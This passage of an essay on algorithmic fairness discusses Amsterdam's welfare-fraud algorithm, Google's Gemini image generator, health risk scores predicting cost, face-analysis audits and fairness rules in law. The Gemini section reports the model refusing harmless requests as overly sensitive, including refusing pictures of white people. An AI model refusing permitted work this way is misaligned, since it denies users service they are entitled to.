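The city's measure also left out many welfare recipients' concern about being profiled. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included people on benefits, asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The developers responded by removing variables such as age, but the council's main objection was to the profiling itself. Equal false positive shares would not have resolved that objection, because profiling can intrude on people's privacy even when it affects everyone equally. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

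### Google's image generator

Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and within three weeks had stopped it from making pictures of people. Users had complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

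*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the system to show a range of people. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as pictures of particular historical groups. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

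Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who wrote the account, denied that the company had meant to exclude any group. Google stopped generating images of people while it improved the feature, and promised extensive testing before turning it back on. The account explains the two mistakes clearly, but it is Google's description of its own failure and gives no figures for how often either mistake occurred.

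Google's goal was sensible. The City of Amsterdam's handbook cites a study in which women made up 11% of the top image results for "CEO", although 27% of American chief executives were women. A tool that copied those results would make female chief executives seem rarer than they were. Showing a range of people corrects this when a request doesn't specify who should be in the picture, but it makes the picture worse when the request does, as with one of Raghavan's examples, "a white veterinarian with a dog".

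The failure resembles one that Wang and colleagues later measured in laboratory tests, where instructions to avoid bias made language models ignore differences that mattered. Raghavan's account implies that a better rule would be to vary people's appearance unless the request or its historical setting determines it. Some requests would still be difficult, since an accurate picture of surgeons in 1950s Boston would show mostly white men, but a teacher making a poster about careers in medicine might want a more varied group.

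### Whether the images hurt anyone

The handbook distinguishes allocation harm, in which a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, from representation harm, in which it shows too many or too few people from a group. A wrong flag in Amsterdam could delay money that someone needed for rent. Gemini's historical pictures did no comparable damage, since nobody lost income or a job because of them.

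Some people still had grounds for complaint. Users who were refused pictures of white people got worse service than others, although they could use another tool. Black people might reasonably object to being shown as soldiers of a regime that persecuted them. Someone who took the pictures for accurate history could get a false idea of who served in the German army. Google itself called some of the images offensive. Nobody has measured how many people saw them, believed them or felt insulted. The harm is plausible but probably small for most people.

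Google meant to help people whom image generators tend to leave out. While the feature was off, neither they nor anyone else could get pictures of people from Gemini. This is equal treatment by levelling down, though a temporary loss of pictures is easier to accept than a missed cancer.

Google's failure was also easier to notice than Smart Check's. Anyone who asked for a picture of a Viking could see that the result was wrong, and complaints reached Google within weeks. A woman whose welfare application led to a request for bank statements couldn't tell whether Smart Check would have flagged a man in the same position. To find that out, the city had to calculate confusion matrices for each group from records that applicants never saw.

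## Measuring harm directly, and the case for keeping the criteria

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure because a needless investigation hurts the person investigated, but the measure did not record how much it hurt them or how much an undetected mistake later harmed people. Critics of the fairness criteria want institutions to start with such effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend designing an algorithm as one would any other policy. The institution lists the people affected and the outcomes that matter to them, works out which policies are feasible, examines the trade-offs and then chooses. They admit that this is hard and must be redone for each new kind of decision.

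### From preferences to a policy

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, turn this advice into a method. Their example is again free rides to court, which matter because missing a hearing can lead to weeks or months in jail. They used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile.

A simple policy would rank clients by how much a ride improves their chance of appearing in court per dollar spent. This favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

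A policymaker who dislikes that gap can include it in the goal:

value of a policy = average benefit per client − Σ λ × |average spending on a group − average spending on everyone|

The sum covers every group the policymaker cares about, and a larger λ means giving up more court appearances for more equal spending. The benefit can also vary between people. A missed hearing might count for more if the client often encounters the police, who could arrest them on a warrant. A computer then calculates what chance of a ride each type of client should get to produce the highest value within the budget, which takes a second or two for 1,000 types.

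The harder part is measuring how rides affect court attendance. The Santa Clara calculation assumes that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, but the paper cites evidence that untargeted offers of rides may not improve attendance. A real office would first need to run an experiment to measure the effect.

Someone also has to choose λ. In 2023 Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose among five policies for the imaginary city described earlier, where half the residents are Black.

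| Share of rides for Black residents | Black residents who avoid jail | White residents who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

The equal split was the most popular policy. Only 19% chose the one that keeps the most people out of jail, and the average respondent wanted 55% of the rides to go to Black residents.

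In a simplified version of the formula, a policymaker counts the people who avoid jail and subtracts λ for each percentage point by which the split of rides differs from 50%. The 30% policy scores 730 − 20λ and the 50% policy scores 710, so the 50% policy is better if λ is above 1. No value of λ makes the 70% policy best, because it is less equal than the 50% policy and keeps fewer people out of jail. Yet many respondents wanted most of the rides to go to Black residents. The 70% policy is best for someone who thinks that keeping one Black resident out of jail is worth as much as keeping between 2.2 and 3.5 white residents out. The method can accommodate that view with a different formula, but only if someone recognizes that the first one doesn't fit.

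In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to heart transplants. They asked people to compare overall results that differed on goals such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity, whereas earlier projects asked which of two patients should get an organ. After about 40 questions per person, they estimated how much weight each participant gave to each goal. They then combined the weights and searched for the allocation policy that scored highest. Their policy reached 95% of the best score possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

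That comparison favours the new policy, because it was designed to maximise this score and the current one wasn't. The score also adds the goals together in fixed proportions, so it can't represent a firm limit on how badly any group may do. Zilberstein and colleagues chose a simple formula because learning more complicated preferences could take far more questions than anyone would answer. They also gave language models the participants' written explanations, but none of the models predicted people's choices better than the formula did.

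### A health algorithm that predicted cost

An institution can weigh its goals carefully and still harm people if it measures the wrong outcome. The best-known example is the hospital programme from which Corbett-Davies and colleagues took their synthetic records. A commercial algorithm helps select which patients receive the programme's extra nurses and appointments. Such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

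*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients who need more care will cost more. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45%.

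| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the scores were roughly calibrated for cost, so the algorithm would have passed a standard calibration check. The third row shows that they were badly calibrated for illness. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport problems, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

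This is label bias, because cost understated illness more for Black patients than for white patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, and other common checks could have increased the harm. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a demographic parity check would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them. In the simulation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, equalising false negative rates for cost reduced the number of Black patients selected by almost half. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would also have passed a conventional validity test, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

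The case also shows that fairness criteria can be useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by applying a calibration check to the right data, comparing levels of illness between groups at the same score.

### What changing the target achieved

According to the study's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used each patient's actual health, which no algorithm has in advance.

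Three new models give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained them in the same way on the same hospital's data, but with different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
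| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, without a fairness constraint or the use of race as an input. The selected patients were also sicker, but they accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is supposed to save money.

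Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The study measured who would be selected and how ill they were, but it did not follow patients to find out whether the new selections improved anyone's health.

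Illness is also an imperfect target, because a record of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnosis, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated the risk in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though it took race into account. They could detect the error because everyone in the survey had a blood test.

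The sickest patients may also not be the ones who benefit most from extra care. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much the programme would improve each patient's health and found almost no correlation between that improvement and the patient's number of chronic conditions (r = 0.05). Their estimate comes from a simple statistical model rather than an experiment, so it is more a reason to run a trial than to choose different patients now.

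Hospitals that have only cost data can still reduce the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which facts a model should use when its target is flawed. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' summary of this work, a cost model can predict medical need better if it uses only signs of current health, not past spending or demographics, because past spending mostly reflects access to care among equally ill patients. Hospitals may also be able to spot a bad target with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of three targets.

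### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The health algorithm also shows how measuring welfare directly can go wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice, since one aim of the programme was to save money. A hospital could therefore have followed the critics' advice, listed its goals, given savings a large weight and ended up with much the same algorithm. A bank, an insurer or a welfare office would usually write its own utility function, the formula that scores each outcome, and the people affected might never see it.

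Small changes to that formula can change the conclusion. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) measured the lender's profit and the applicants' welfare using German credit data. When fairness was defined as the welfare of the worse-off group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit. When it was defined as equal welfare for both groups, full equality left the lender with less than 75%. A lender could therefore protect its profit by choosing the first definition.

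Gupta and colleagues also found some support for the critics. The policies that best balanced accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when measured by profit and welfare. They propose showing everyone affected the full range of possible results before anyone chooses a policy. This helps only if the institution invites those people and accepts their choice.

Even an honest institution may lack the data. The ride programme needs an experiment, and the lending models discussed earlier depend on guesses about how borrowers will fare over several years. A harmful system can remain in use for a long time while a regulator waits for such evidence. A fairness criterion needs much less information, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can apply one in many settings without knowing much about any of them. They also accept that a fair procedure, such as keeping race out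 of medical decisions, might win people's trust and so lead to better results.

### What outsiders can check

Error rates are particularly useful when the task should be equally easy for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the examples of transcribing speech and identifying a person's sex from a photograph. Diabetes is more common in some groups, so a gap in error rates may be a poor measure of the quality of a model that predicts it. There is no similar reason for the gap found in a study of leading speech recognition systems, which made twice as many mistakes with Black speakers as with white ones. The developers probably used too little speech from Black people.

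Audits of commercial face analysis show that publishing a gap in error rates can help. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people by sex. The products misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. The auditors needed only a set of labelled photographs and access to the products.

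Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap narrowed mainly because the products improved for the people they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. This comparison makes it more likely that publicity caused the improvement, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's earlier versions in the same way. Better accuracy doesn't settle whether the technology benefits people, since a company or police force could use it for surveillance.

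### Criteria in law and standards

US employment law uses a fairness criterion to flag practices that an employer must then justify. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees, a disparity that lawyers call disparate impact, and it had little to do with the work. The company's motives did not matter, but it could have kept the requirement if the jobs had needed it.

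The four-fifths rule loosens demographic parity by requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's, which gives regulators a threshold to check. In an example from *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), an employer that hires 25% of female applicants should hire at least 20% of male applicants. Regulators treat a lower ratio as evidence of a problem, and the employer can respond by showing that its selection method is necessary for the job.

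People now disagree about whether the government should enforce such rules. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that scholars dispute whether disparate impact laws are compatible with the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these laws low priority, arguing that they push employers to consider race and balance their workforces. The order did not repeal the laws, so workers can still sue, and some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws of their own. Part of the disagreement is about how employers behave, because a ratio meant to flag possible discrimination becomes a quota if employers hire to meet it.

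Idaho's failed 2019 bill on pretrial risk tools would have gone further by requiring equal error rates, a rule that treats every gap as a violation, even one that comes from different base rates. But that same year, Idaho opened the data and records behind these tools to public inspection, auditing and testing. Outsiders can therefore look for unequal errors without the law requiring error rates to be equal.

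European standards bodies face a similar choice in drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias in AI systems that is meant to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission officially lists such a standard, regulators presume that companies following it meet the matching requirements of the Act. A standard that tells companies to measure disparities, investigate them and record the reasons uses disparities as an alarm, but if it sets a maximum gap, many companies will aim for that number.

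### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to it. A measure matches a fair distribution of benefits only under certain assumptions, and an institution that optimises for the measure can easily break them. For example, a group's low approval rate may be a sign that a bank is excluding the group, but the bank can raise the rate by lending to people who can't repay, which harms the group.

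The four-fifths rule has the same weakness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The table shows three ways to raise the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Change | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Hire eight more women | 40 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.8 |
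| Hire ten fewer men | 30 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.8 |
| Discourage 25 women who would have been rejected from applying | 40 of 100 | 24 of 75 | 0.8 |

Only the first change gets more women hired. The original ratio of 0.6 was a useful reason to look at how the employer chose people. Once employers know that a ratio of 0.8 keeps regulators away, reaching it reveals much less about how they hire.

Direct measures of welfare can also become unreliable. If hospitals received more money for patients with more chronic conditions, doctors would have a reason to record more conditions, and the count of chronic conditions, the target that improved the health algorithm, would become less reliable.

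Regulators can make a measure harder to game by collecting more than one number. In the hiring example, they could use counts of applicants and hires to distinguish the three changes that produce the same ratio. A minimum hiring rate for each group removes the incentive to hire fewer men, though an employer could still meet it by discouraging applications. Auditors can keep their test data private and check groups that the institution did not adjust for, such as parents in Amsterdam.
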